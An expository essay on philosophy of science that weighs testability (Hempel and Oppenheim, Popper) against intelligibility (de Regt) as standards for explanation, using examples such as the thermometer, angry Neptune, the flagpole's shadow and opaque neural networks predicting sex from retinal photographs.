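# Intelligibility and testability as standards for scientific explanation

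## Two standards for judging an explanation

A scientific explanation answers a "why" question, such as why the planets move as they do, why a bridge fell, or why one patient recovered and another did not. Often several answers compete, and people need a way to choose among them. Philosophers of science have defended two standards. The first is whether the facts follow logically from the explanation and whether observation or experiment could show it to be wrong. The second is whether the explanation lets people understand what it explains.

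Many good explanations are both intelligible and testable, so the choice of standard matters mainly when an explanation meets only one. Equations may predict the right numbers even though the people who use them don't understand why. A story about hidden motives may make sense to everyone who hears it but be untestable because it fits any outcome.

A standard of this sort is a *control of explanation*, meaning that people use it to decide whether to accept, revise or reject a proposed explanation. A standard works as a control only if failing it has consequences. For example, a chemist uses understanding as a control if she would send an obscure explanation back for more work even though it passed its tests. Enjoying clear explanations is not enough if she would still keep the obscure one.

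### The thermometer

When a mercury thermometer is put into hot water, the mercury first drops, then rises. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) began *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* with this small surprise. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands, the space inside it grows, and the mercury sinks. The mercury then heats up and expands considerably more than glass does, so the column rises quickly.

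Hempel and Oppenheim divided an explanation like this into two parts. The *explanandum* is the statement describing what needs explaining, in this case that the mercury dropped and then rose. They meant the sentence and not the event, since only a sentence can follow logically from other sentences. The *explanans* consists of the statements that someone puts forward to explain it. Here it holds some particular facts and some general laws:

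- **Facts:** the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and someone has just put it into hot water.
- **Laws:** glass and mercury expand by certain amounts when they warm up, and glass conducts heat poorly.

The explanation needs each of its parts. Without the law about conduction, the explanans would allow the glass and the mercury to warm up together, so it would give no reason to expect the drop. The rise would not follow without the law that mercury expands more than glass.

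The same statements could have served as a prediction if someone had written them down before the thermometer went into the water. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction share one logical form. The difference is whether people derive the fact before or after they know it.

### What each standard asks

*Deducibility* means that the explanandum follows logically from the explanans. Anyone who accepts a full statement of the facts and laws about the thermometer but denies that the mercury will drop and then rise contradicts themselves. *Testability* means that observation or experiment could show some consequence of the explanans to be false. Hempel and Oppenheim require both for a sound explanation, and they also require the explanans to use general laws and to be true.

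A stricter standard is *independent testability*, which requires an explanation to have consequences other than the fact it explains. The thermometer account has many. For example, if it is right, a thermometer made of a glass that barely expands should show almost no drop, and anyone with the materials can build one to check.

Hempel and Oppenheim asked only that a test be possible "at least in principle". An explanation is testable in principle if some possible observation would count against it, whether or not anyone can make that observation. It is testable now if somebody has the instruments, money and time to make it. Before a Soviet probe first photographed the far side of the Moon in 1959, nobody could check an explanation of that side's craters, but everyone knew roughly that checking would involve going around the Moon to look. An explanation in that position is untested, which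 is different from having failed a test.

The test may also be indirect. Nobody sees a gravitational field, but physicists can test claims about its strength by watching how bodies move in it. But no possible experiment could even indirectly test the claim that a butterfly has its colouring because it was intended in the design of the universe. Hempel and Oppenheim rejected explanations from purposes of that kind for this reason.

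The second standard needs careful definition because "understanding" covers several things. *Intelligibility* is the quality of a theory or representation that lets particular people use it to reason about its subject, so it depends on their skills. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher Henk de Regt considers theories intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposes a criterion that also varies with context, so a theory can become intelligible or stop being so over time.

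The thermometer example shows what it means to use a theory. Suppose someone moves the thermometer from a warm room into ice water. A reader who has followed the account can predict, without calculating anything, that the mercury column should rise briefly before it falls, because the glass shrinks first and squeezes the mercury up. This prediction also provides an independent test of the explanation. The two standards can support each other in this way, because people who can reason with an explanation are well placed to find out where it might be wrong.

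Such reasoning gives a person understanding, which can be narrow or broad. *Understanding why* means grasping the explanation of a particular fact, such as that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. *Objectual understanding* means grasping how the parts of a whole subject fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Both forms differ from the *sense of understanding*, the feeling that one has understood, which may be mistaken. Conspiracy theories, for example, often give people this feeling.

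### Four combinations

An explanation may be testable or not, and intelligible or not, which gives four combinations.

| | People can reason with it | People cannot reason with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Testable in principle** | The mercury dropped because the heat reached the glass first. | A computer labelled a photograph "woman" because millions of listed multiplications gave that result. |
| **Not testable** | A bombed town gave up because its people had borne all they could, where giving up is the only sign that they had. | A fever broke because of an influence that leaves no trace and follows no rule anyone can state. |

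Both standards accept the thermometer and both reject the fever. They disagree about the other two.

The list of multiplications does well on the first standard. Anyone who carries out the calculations will arrive at the label, so the explanandum follows from the explanans. If someone alters the photograph, the same procedure gives a definite new result to compare with the computer's output. But a person who read every line would learn no way to work out the label of the next photograph except by doing all the calculations again.

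The example of the bombed town is adapted from an argument by the sociologist Edgar Zilsel, which Hempel and Oppenheim repeat. People know from their own lives what exhaustion and fear are like, so they can easily see why a town's morale would collapse, but they could see just as easily why the bombing had made the town defiant. Because the explanation fits both outcomes, neither can test it. It would become testable if someone found a way to measure exhaustion beforehand and a law connecting it with surrender. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed that empathy can help researchers find such laws.

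An explanation's column in the table also depends on the reader. Many people find the basic ideas of relativity stranger than the phenomena they explain, but trained physicists reason with them every day. *Entelechy*, a vital force that some biologists once invoked to explain living things, is harder to place. Hempel and Oppenheim used it as their example of an explanation that sounds familiar but offers no tests and no laws. It belongs in the left column if "intelligible" means familiar, but probably in the right column if "intelligible" means usable in reasoning, because nobody could use it to work out what an embryo would do next.

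Familiarity varies between people and periods, so Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that it "cannot serve as a standard" for explanations. This is a strong objection to familiarity. It less clearly rules out intelligibility in de Regt's sense, which also varies between people but rests on skills that they can teach and check.

A person can require both intelligibility and agreement with the evidence. In a 2017 book, de Regt argued that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. The book's reviewer, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), worried that "just-so stories", made up after the event to suit what everyone already knows, might still meet these conditions. The worry seems fair, because fitting known facts is easier than surviving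 a test that could have gone the other way. A person who holds both standards therefore still has to say how strict each one should be. Someone who insists on both in full must reject both the list of multiplications and the bombed town, and may be left with no explanation.

### Neural networks

The list of multiplications is a real case. A *machine-learning model* is a computer program that learns from examples how to do a task. In the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the science writer Anna Davour compares ordinary software to a recipe whose steps a programmer has written. Machine learning suits tasks that nobody knows how to write a recipe for, such as recognising the objects in a picture.

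A *neural network* is a type of machine-learning model loosely inspired by the brain. It consists of many simple nodes, usually arranged in layers. Each connection between two nodes has a *weight*, a number that represents its strength. A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. Each node in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the total and passes the result on. The network's final output is a number, which might represent how strongly the photograph counts as a picture of a cat.

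*Training* sets the network's weights. At first they are more or less arbitrary and the answers are poor. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this with a great many examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers of an image network might come to detect edges and later ones faces or whole objects, but these patterns emerge from the adjustments and are not programmed in.

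Size makes the result hard to follow. The physicist John Hopfield's network of 1982 had 30 nodes and 435 connections, so a patient person could keep track of all its numbers. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, can contain more than a trillion. An engineer who has the file can inspect every one of them, which is why *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes networks as structurally transparent even though people do not understand their inner workings. A network spreads what it has learned across many nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers often cannot isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour, or trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. *Opacity* means that people cannot trace the outputs to reasons they can grasp, even when every step of the computation is open to view. Training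 can be opaque too, and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from the opacity of the trained model.

An opaque model can still predict well. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 84,743 people in a British health study. The network then correctly identified the person's sex in 86.5% of new photographs from that study and 78.6% of 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. Clinicians knew of no distinct features that would let them do the same. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists who had not yet been trained in the task, and the doctors did no better than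 chance. Researchers have since measured some average differences between men's and women's retinas, but Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still called the specific features behind such predictions elusive.

Two facts that need explaining are easy to confuse here. One is that the network labelled this photograph "woman". The weights and the photograph entail that label, but they give a doctor nothing to reason with. The other is that women's retinas differ from men's in some way that a network can detect. The network's arithmetic does not explain that difference, however accurate the labels are. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a model may predict accurately because it has picked up a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident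 of its training data. Accuracy alone does not show which of these the model has picked up.

The choice between the standards therefore matters in practice. A hospital may have to decide whether to rely on a model that passes every test its staff can devise but that none of them understands. A scientist may have an explanation that makes excellent sense but no instrument that could check it. Which standard should decide when only one is met? And what should people do with an explanation that they understand but cannot yet test?

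## Explanation as deduction from testable laws

Hempel and Oppenheim turned the first standard into four conditions. A sound explanation has to meet all of them:

- **R1, deduction:** the explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- **R2, laws:** the explanans contains general laws, and the deduction would fail without them.
- **R3, testability:** observation or experiment could test the explanans, at least in principle.
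- **R4, truth:** the sentences of the explanans are true.

R1 to R3 concern logic, so a person can check them by thinking about the sentences, but whether R4 is met depends on what the world is like.

R2 rules out deductions that are valid but empty. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel retells a story by the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing glasses and stood them, still hot from the suds, upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles grew from under the rims and then shrank back. "The bubbles grew and then shrank" implies that the bubbles grew, but nobody would accept it as the reason they grew. A better explanation is that the hot glass warmed the cool air inside, which expanded and pushed the soap film outwards until everything cooled. The gas laws connect the warming with the growth. Without them, the warming would be just another event that came before the bubbles.

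The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that people often explain things without any laws. If your knee knocks the table and ink runs onto the carpet, you know exactly why the carpet is stained, and a caveman would know just as well. Hempel replied that such explanations take laws for granted. A caveman who assumes that every opaque liquid stains every cloth, for example, will wrongly expect mercury to stain a rug. Hempel seems right that the explanation commits people to laws, but it is less clear that they must be able to state those laws before anyone accepts their explanation.

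Hempel and Oppenheim considered having R4 require only strong evidence instead of truth. They decided against it because an explanation that scientists have since abandoned could then have once been correct. For example, chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things released. With the weaker requirement, this explanation could have been correct for some decades and then stopped being correct, although fires burned in the same way throughout. It is more natural to say that the explanation was never correct but that people once had good reason to believe it. The drawback of requiring truth is that nobody can be certain that an explanation meets R4, and scientists can only judge whether it does by weighing the evidence they have.

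R3 is redundant because R1 already implies it. The explanandum describes something observable, such as the mercury dropping, and R1 requires the explanans to entail that description. The explanans therefore has at least one consequence that observation could have contradicted, which makes it testable. Hempel and Oppenheim saw this and listed R3 separately only because some explanations that people had actually proposed violate it.

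The argument is valid, but it shows how little R3 requires. One testable consequence is enough to satisfy it, even if that consequence is the fact the explanans was invented to explain. Because that fact was already known, the explanans could not have failed the test.

### Explanation and prediction

The account of the thermometer could have served as a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had known the explanans in time could have predicted the explanandum from it. Many everyday explanations do not meet this standard. People may say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody who knew only about the tyre and the speed could have predicted the accident. Predicting it would also have required some laws about how cars behave and more facts about this car.

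Hempel later split the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, because a good answer to "why did this happen?" must give people grounds to expect the event, with certainty or at least with reasonable probability. Otherwise they would have no reason to say "that explains it". He left open the second, that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation, because people can predict some things from signs that do not seem to explain them.

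His example of the link between the two is a pump. In the seventeenth century, pumps could not lift water more than about 34 feet above the surface of a well, which puzzled Galileo. Galileo's pupil Torricelli suggested that air has weight. The air presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe until the column of water presses down as hard as the air does. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should hold up a column of mercury only 34/14 feet high, or a little under two and a half feet. Torricelli tested this and found a column of that height. There is less air overhead on a mountain, so the column should be shorter there. Pascal's brother-in-law carried a tube of mercury up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, and found that it was. The explanation of why pumps failed could be tested with mercury and on a mountain because it rested on general laws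 about fluids.

### Familiarity and understanding

Explanations that meet the four conditions can still seem strange. Some people hold that to explain something is to reduce it to what is already familiar, and Hempel and Oppenheim argued against them in two stages. The first stage shows that familiarity is not necessary:

1. If a sound explanation had to be familiar, it could never use ideas stranger than the fact it explains.
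2. Some sound explanations do use stranger ideas. Everyone has seen things fall, but the law of gravitation, which explains the fall, is much less familiar. The same is true of relativity and the facts it explains.
3. So a sound explanation need not be familiar.

The second stage shows that familiarity is not sufficient:

1. If familiarity were enough, every explanation that sounded familiar would be sound.
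2. Entelechy, the supposed vital force, sounds familiar but comes with no tests and no laws.
3. So an explanation can be familiar without being sound.

Hempel and Oppenheim argued that "explanatory power never resides in a concept" but in the laws that use it. They accepted explanations that appeal to the gravitational field, though it is as invisible as an entelechy, because physicists have laws about how strong the field is and how bodies move in it. An astronomer can use these laws to work out where a planet should be tonight and then look. A biologist who says that an entelechy guides an embryo has no law from which to work out the next stage of its growth.

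Entelechy therefore fails R2 and R3, and it must also fail R1. If every explanans that entails an observable fact is testable, then an untestable explanans entails no observable fact. "An entelechy guides the embryo" is compatible with whatever the embryo does, so it does not entail how the embryo actually grows.

Hempel and Oppenheim made the same argument about empathy. It is not necessary for explanation, because a psychologist may be able to predict a psychotic patient's behaviour from general principles without being able to imagine the patient's state of mind. It is not sufficient either, because people can empathise strongly with someone they have completely misjudged. The bombed town also shows that empathy is not sufficient, since its surrender and its defiance would have been equally easy to understand.

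Hempel and Oppenheim's opponents confused two senses of "understanding". One is psychological, a feeling of familiarity. To understand a phenomenon in the other sense, which Hempel and Oppenheim called theoretical or cognitive, is to show that it is a special case of a general regularity. Hempel illustrates this sense with a passage from Galileo. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots furthest when it points up at 45 degrees. Galileo derived this from his laws of motion, and a character in his dialogue remarks that understanding why it happens is worth far more than hearing it from others or even seeing it repeatedly. Galileo also derived from these laws that two shots aimed equally far above and below 45 degrees travel the same distance, which he thought nobody had observed.

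Does this mean that understanding is an aim of explanation after all? Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, argues that for Hempel it does. The difficulty is that Hempel seems to have held three views that do not fit together:

- Whether an explanation gives someone understanding depends on that person's beliefs and abilities.
- Whether an explanation is good does not depend on anyone's beliefs or abilities.
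- A good explanation is one that provides understanding.

Some philosophers conclude that Hempel contradicted himself. Others, including de Regt, think he never really held the third view and used "scientific understanding" as another name for explanation. Hu quotes several passages in which Hempel says plainly that explanation aims at understanding, and resolves the contradiction by specifying whose understanding counts. On Hu's account, an explanation is good if it would let ideal scientists understand, whether or not it helps anyone else. These scientists can tell whether each statement is true, see what follows from it, and apply the theory to new cases.

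On this reading, each condition has a purpose. Without a deduction or a strong inductive argument (Hu's version of R1 allows both), the ideal scientists would have no grounds to expect the event. If there were no laws, or if the laws were false, they could not see it as part of a general pattern. Hu admits that Hempel never mentioned ideal scientists, so the solution is a proposal about what he could have said. There is better evidence that Hempel saw understanding as the purpose of his standard. But understanding is not a separate test within it. An explanation that meets the four conditions cannot be rejected because actual people cannot follow it, since the ideal scientists still can.

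### Angry Neptune

The fact being explained can be enough for an explanation to satisfy R3. Popper (1983) wanted to rule this out in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, a book he wrote mostly in the 1950s. Like Hempel and Oppenheim, he wanted an explanans that is true and entails the explanandum. But because people will seldom know that the explanans is true, he argued, they should have evidence for it that does not come from the explanandum.

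Popper's example is a conversation about the sea. One person asks why it is so rough today, and another answers that Neptune is very angry. Asked for evidence, the second person points to the waves and adds that the sea is always rough when Neptune is angry. This explanation meets most of the 1948 conditions. "The sea is rough whenever Neptune is angry" has the form of a law. Together with "Neptune is angry today", it entails that the sea is rough today, so the explanans satisfies R1 and therefore R3. The only remaining obstacle is R4, because nobody has offered a way to find out whether Neptune is angry. Popper called such explanations *ad hoc* (Latin for "for this purpose") and regarded them as almost circular.

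Popper showed that it is not enough to require an explanation of the rough sea to have some other testable consequence. The statement "The sea is rough today, these plums are juicy, and all ravens are black" entails that the sea is rough, and anyone can test its other consequences by biting into a plum or looking for a white raven. Yet it does not explain why the sea is rough.

He therefore required that explanations use universal laws, which must themselves be testable, together with statements of the particular conditions. A law applies everywhere and at all times, so people can test it on other seas and other days, and today's rough sea becomes one instance of an effect that they can look for again. The deduction must also depend on the law. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement, but the roughness of the sea can be deduced without it, so the second half of R2, which requires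 that the deduction fail without the laws, excludes it.

Even this leaves a loophole, which Hempel and Oppenheim had found in 1948. Suppose someone wants to explain why Mount Everest has snow on top, and offers these two premises:

1. All metals conduct heat well.
2. Either the Eiffel Tower is a metal object that conducts heat badly, or Mount Everest has snow on top.

Both premises are true. The law about metals rules out the first half of premise 2, so it follows that Everest has snow on top. The deduction would fail without the law. Any law could "explain" any fact in this way. The problem is premise 2. Anyone who accepts the law about metals can learn that premise 2 is true only by learning that there is snow on Everest, so the argument could never have predicted the snow. To exclude such cases, Hempel and Oppenheim added the condition that, even if the laws are true, there must be a way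 to verify the particular facts without also verifying the explanandum. This is very close to what Popper wanted. The particular facts, as well as the laws, have to be independently testable.

### How independent must a test be?

Bamford's doctoral thesis, *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (1989), attacks the notion of an ad hoc hypothesis. In ordinary English, a hypothesis is ad hoc if somebody introduced it to deal with one particular problem. In Popper's sense, it must also lack independent tests. A hypothesis introduced to solve one problem may still be independently testable. In the early nineteenth century, for example, astronomers could not make the motion of Uranus fit Newton's theory. Le Verrier and Adams each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They introduced this planet to solve a particular problem, but anyone could test the idea by pointing a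 telescope at the right part of the sky, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there.

People also tend to call a hypothesis untestable when nobody has yet tested it. When Galileo saw mountains on the Moon, Lodovico della Colombe defended the old belief that the Moon is a perfect sphere by proposing that a smooth, transparent crystal covered them. Some later writers describe the crystal as undetectable, but Bamford points out that it would stop a visitor from climbing the mountains. Although fanciful and unsupported by evidence, the proposal was testable in principle, and the first Moon landing refuted it if nothing had done so earlier.

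Bamford concludes that a hypothesis is ad hoc in Popper's strict sense only if it is logically equivalent to the fact it explains. This goes slightly too far, because a hypothesis could go beyond the fact without being more testable, for example by adding an influence that leaves no trace. Still, far fewer hypotheses are ad hoc in this sense than the frequent use of the label suggests. Even the explanation that the sea is rough because Neptune is angry may not be. If Neptune cannot be angry and calm at once, the sea should never be rough in one place and smooth in another, which anyone can check.

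Bamford also denies that the conversation about Neptune is circular. The second speaker offers the waves as evidence of Neptune's anger, and the anger as an explanation of the waves. The argument would be circular if the speaker also offered the anger as evidence that there are waves, but there is no need to, since both people can see them. The conversation would have the same structure if the speaker had explained the waves by a storm out at sea and cited the waves as evidence of the storm, and that would be a perfectly good explanation.

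Hempel describes a real case of this kind. The spectrum of a star's light has dark lines at certain wavelengths. Astronomers explain the lines by elements in the star's atmosphere, such as hydrogen and calcium, which absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be the only evidence that the star contains hydrogen. Hempel called such explanations *self-evidencing* and defended them.

The explanation of the star's dark lines seems to differ from the Neptune explanation in its law. Physicists have tested the law that hydrogen absorbs these wavelengths in the laboratory, where they can identify hydrogen in other ways. Nobody has tested the law connecting anger with waves in a case where they had another way of knowing that Neptune was angry. A reasonable version of Popper's demand would therefore require that the laws have passed tests on other cases, and that the particular facts could be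 checked by some other possible observation. Requiring only a further consequence is too weak, because juicy plums can supply one, but requiring separate evidence for every statement is too strong, because astronomers would have to give up the explanation of the dark lines.

Bamford would replace the demand for independent testability with a simpler rule that explanations must not be circular. This rules out some bad explanations that independent testability allows. "The sea is rough, and Homer liked it" has an independent consequence about Homer, but it is useless as an explanation of why the sea is not smooth. Avoiding circularity is not enough, though, because Neptune's anger is a bad explanation even though, on Bamford's own account, it is not circular.

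### Degrees of testability and depth

Popper held that testability comes in degrees and that science progresses by moving to more testable explanations. A theory is more testable the more it rules out. "All metals expand when heated" rules out more than "copper expands when heated", because a piece of iron that didn't expand would refute it too. Precision also makes a theory more testable. Many measurements that fit "copper expands when heated" would refute the claim that a metre of copper grows by about 0.017 millimetres for each degree.

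According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper gave weight to a successful prediction only if it was risky. Einstein's theory implied that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, which was very unlikely according to the physics of the time. Observations in 1919 agreed with this prediction, though they could easily have contradicted it. By contrast, Popper thought psychoanalysts could make any behaviour fit their theories, so no behaviour supported those theories.

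Measuring how much a theory rules out is harder. One theory clearly rules out more than another if everything that would refute the second would also refute the first. Bamford uses penguins to show how limited this comparison is. "All penguins have light fronts and dark backs" is more testable than "all penguins have light fronts". But neither can be ranked this way against "all penguins have dark fronts", since different birds would refute it. Popper's ranking therefore works well for comparing a theory with a strengthened version of it, but less well for comparing genuine rivals.

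Explanations of laws raise another problem. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that Kepler's laws of planetary motion can be deduced from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law of gases. This is the same problem as in the plums and ravens example, but requiring universal laws does not solve it here, because Kepler's laws and Boyle's law are all universal. The combination clearly does not explain Kepler's laws in the way Newton's theory does, but Hempel and Oppenheim could not say exactly what the difference was and left it as an open problem.

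Popper had a partial answer in his idea of *depth*. People often say that Kepler's laws follow from Newton's theory. Strictly speaking, they contradict it. Let *a* be a planet's average distance from the Sun and *T* the time it takes to go round once. Kepler's third law says that

*a*³/*T*² = constant,

with the same constant for every planet. From Newton's theory, in suitable units and ignoring the pull of the other planets, it follows that

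*a*³/*T*² = *m*₀ + *m*₁,

where *m*₀ is the mass of the Sun and *m*₁ the mass of the planet. The results agree only if all the planets have equal masses or none at all. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the mass of the Sun, so its value should be about a tenth of a percent higher than that of a very light planet. Similarly, Galileo held that a falling stone gains speed at a constant rate. According to Newton's theory the rate increases slightly as the stone gets closer to the centre of the Earth.

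Newton's theory therefore explains the older laws by correcting them. For Popper, this is a sure sign that a theory has gone deeper. It also shows that the explanation isn't circular, since a theory that contradicts a law cannot merely repeat it. Combining Kepler's laws with Boyle's, by contrast, corrects neither. Popper did not think that every deeper theory must correct its predecessor. Maxwell's theory of light, for example, went deeper than Fresnel's wave theory without correcting it.

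The example causes trouble for the four conditions. True statements cannot entail a false one, so if Kepler's third law is slightly false, no explanans can satisfy both R1 and R4 for it, and nobody can explain the law as Kepler stated it. People can instead explain a corrected law and why Kepler's version comes so close. Hempel and Oppenheim partly acknowledged this when they wrote that general relativity explains the earlier laws of planetary motion and "slightly modifies" them.

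Popper admitted that he could not fully analyse depth, which seems to be something a person grasps, but he did not judge theories by it. In his account, a theory's depth, coherence and beauty may guide a scientist's imagination, while its testability determines whether it is interesting and the test results determine whether scientists keep it.

### Theories and rules for calculating

Popper agreed that theories are useful for making predictions, but he rejected *instrumentalism*, his name for the view that they are "nothing but" instruments for producing correct predictions, and so neither true nor false. This view may seem to follow if tests decide everything.

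He compared theories with what he called computation rules, such as sailors' navigation tables. Sailors can keep using a table that works for slow ships even if it is useless in a fast aircraft. But if a universal theory fails somewhere, it is false, and scientists start looking for a better one. If two theories give the same results in every application that anyone cares about, an engineer can use whichever is more convenient, but a physicist will look for a situation in which the results differ, even if nobody was interested in it before.

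Popper also distinguished predicting events of a known kind, such as the next eclipse, from predicting events of a new kind. Physicists learned from Einstein's theory, for example, that mass could turn into energy, which nobody had seriously considered before. It is hard to see how they could have learned this from a theory that does not describe the world at all.

Popper's sharpest criticism was of physicists and philosophers who treated quantum theory as only a successful method of calculation. He summed up their attitude as "The formalism delivers the goods. What else do you want?" and said they would dismiss questions about how atoms and electrons actually interact as pointless. Popper thought this answer was too easy. He accepted theories entirely on the basis of tests, but he also wanted them to help people find out what the world is like.

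He conceded that a determined instrumentalist could explain away all his arguments. Several of these arguments show only that scientists treat theories differently from tables, which they might do even if they misunderstood what theories are. The argument from new kinds of events is better, because people compiling a table normally include only the kinds of cases they already have in mind. But it supports the view that a theory describes the world only where the theory has led people to something new. If a theory and a table give the same correct answers about familiar cases, those answers alone do not show which of them describes the world.

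## Deductions and predictions that do not explain

From about 1958, critics of Hempel and Oppenheim looked for counterexamples to their account. Some were deductions that meet all four conditions but do not seem to explain anything. Others were explanations that most people accept, although nobody could have used them to predict the event. The philosopher Wesley Salmon collected the best-known cases in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*.

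### The flagpole and its shadow

A flagpole 10 metres tall stands on level ground, and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle, in which

height = shadow × tan 45°.

Since tan 45° is 1, the shadow must be 10 metres long. This deduction explains the length of the shadow. But someone who has measured only the shadow can use the same law to deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall. This second deduction is equally valid, its premises are just as true and testable, and it meets all four conditions. But it does not explain the pole's height, because the pole is that tall due to whoever made it, not due to its shadow.

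The case is an objection to the claim that meeting the four conditions is enough for a good explanation, but it leaves open whether a good explanation must meet them. Salmon's diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around. The equation does not reflect this difference, because it can be solved for either length.

Hempel discussed a case with the same structure. The time *t* that a pendulum takes to swing there and back depends on its length *l* and on the acceleration of free fall, *g*:

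*t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*).

From the law relating a pendulum's length to its period, one can deduce that a pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth, or deduce the length from the period. People readily explain the period by the length, but not the reverse. Hempel suggested that they may be thinking about control, since a clockmaker can change the length at will and the period will change with it. He doubted this because the clockmaker can also change the period at will, by changing the length. He concluded that common sense gives no clear grounds for accepting one deduction as an explanation and refusing the other.

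This reply is weak because it assumes that the pendulum stays in one place. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum would have a period of nearly five seconds but would still be 100 centimetres long. Similarly, the flagpole's shadow lengthens to about 17 metres when the sun sinks to 30 degrees, but the pole's height stays the same.

Requiring an explanation to cite something earlier would exclude some deductions that do not explain. For example, astronomers can deduce last year's eclipse from today's positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun, but those positions do not explain it. The rule would not help with the pendulum, because a pendulum has its length and its period at the same time. Hempel declined to add even this rule, because he thought it unclear what "bringing about" an event could mean.

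Sylvain Bromberger, who devised the flagpole case, proposed a repair that does not mention causes. In his view, people ask why something is so when it seems to break a general rule, and the correct answer draws on a law of the form "this never happens unless...". On Earth, no pendulum has a period of two seconds unless it is about 100 centimetres long, so the length can explain the period. The reverse statement, that no pendulum is 100 centimetres long unless it swings with a period of two seconds, is false because a pendulum of that length can hang still. The period therefore cannot explain the length. However, restricting the reverse statement to swinging pendulums makes it true, and it is hard to see what would rule out this restriction. Salmon reports that Paul Teller later showed that the repair fails even for the cases Bromberger meant it to cover.

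### The barometer and the pills

When a barometer falls sharply, a storm usually follows. Suppose one always does. A sailor who sees the barometer fall can then correctly deduce that a storm is coming. But the falling barometer does not explain the storm, because changes in the atmosphere produce both. This case is an objection to the claim that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation, a claim Hempel had left open.

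Hempel considered a medical example, Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks and an early sign of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a high fever, but would not say that the patient developed the fever because of the spots. Hempel suggested that people may hesitate to say this because they doubt it is a law that measles always follows the spots. Injecting a little of the virus into one part of the cheek might produce the spots without the disease. If so, the supposed law is false and the explanation fails R4, even though doctors can safely rely on the spots in practice. Similarly, putting a barometer in a jar and pumping out the air makes it fall, but no storm follows.

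This is a good reply for barometers and spots, but not for the flagpole, where nobody doubts the law. The tides are another difficulty. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides follow the position and phase of the Moon. The Moon really was the cause, and if the sailors' rule was strict, as Salmon supposes, they could deduce when the tide would be high. But they had no idea how the Moon could move the sea, and Salmon holds that nobody could explain the tides until Newton supplied the connection. Hempel could answer that the sailors had a shallow explanation and Newton a deeper one. That is reasonable, but he would be conceding that two deductions can both meet his conditions and differ greatly in how much they explain.

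In the third case, a man called John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. No man who regularly takes these pills becomes pregnant. Together with the fact that Jones is a man who took them, this entails that he did not become pregnant, and the deduction would fail without the general statement. But the pills made no difference, because Jones would not have become pregnant anyway. Salmon also describes a person in a funny hat who casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, because all salt dissolves in water with or without a spell.

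These cases are objections to R2. Hempel held that general laws make a particular fact relevant to the event it explains. The law about men who take the pills connects Jones's taking them with his not becoming pregnant, but the pills are still irrelevant. Salmon notes that technical rules can exclude such examples as long as the explanations are deductive. One could, for instance, forbid laws that include unnecessary conditions, which would exclude the law about the pills because no man becomes pregnant with or without them.

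### Explanations that could not have been predictions

By the 1960s Hempel no longer required every explanation to be a deduction. Suppose a patient recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection after a doctor gives her penicillin. An explanation that cites the penicillin makes her quick recovery very probable but doesn't entail it, because most such infections, but not all, clear up quickly with penicillin.

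Relaxing R1 in this way allows arguments with true premises to support opposite conclusions, which cannot happen with valid deductions. For example, some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin, and if the patient has one of those, a quick recovery was improbable despite the treatment. Hempel therefore required people to use the most specific relevant information they have. Whether they should accept a statistical explanation then depends partly on what they know at the time.

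The philosopher Michael Scriven offered a case that fails even the relaxed requirement. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that affects the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, but only about 25% of them do. A doctor who knows that a man has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that he will not get paresis. If the man gets it anyway, Scriven argued, the syphilis explains why. The case is an objection to R1 and to the claim that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction.

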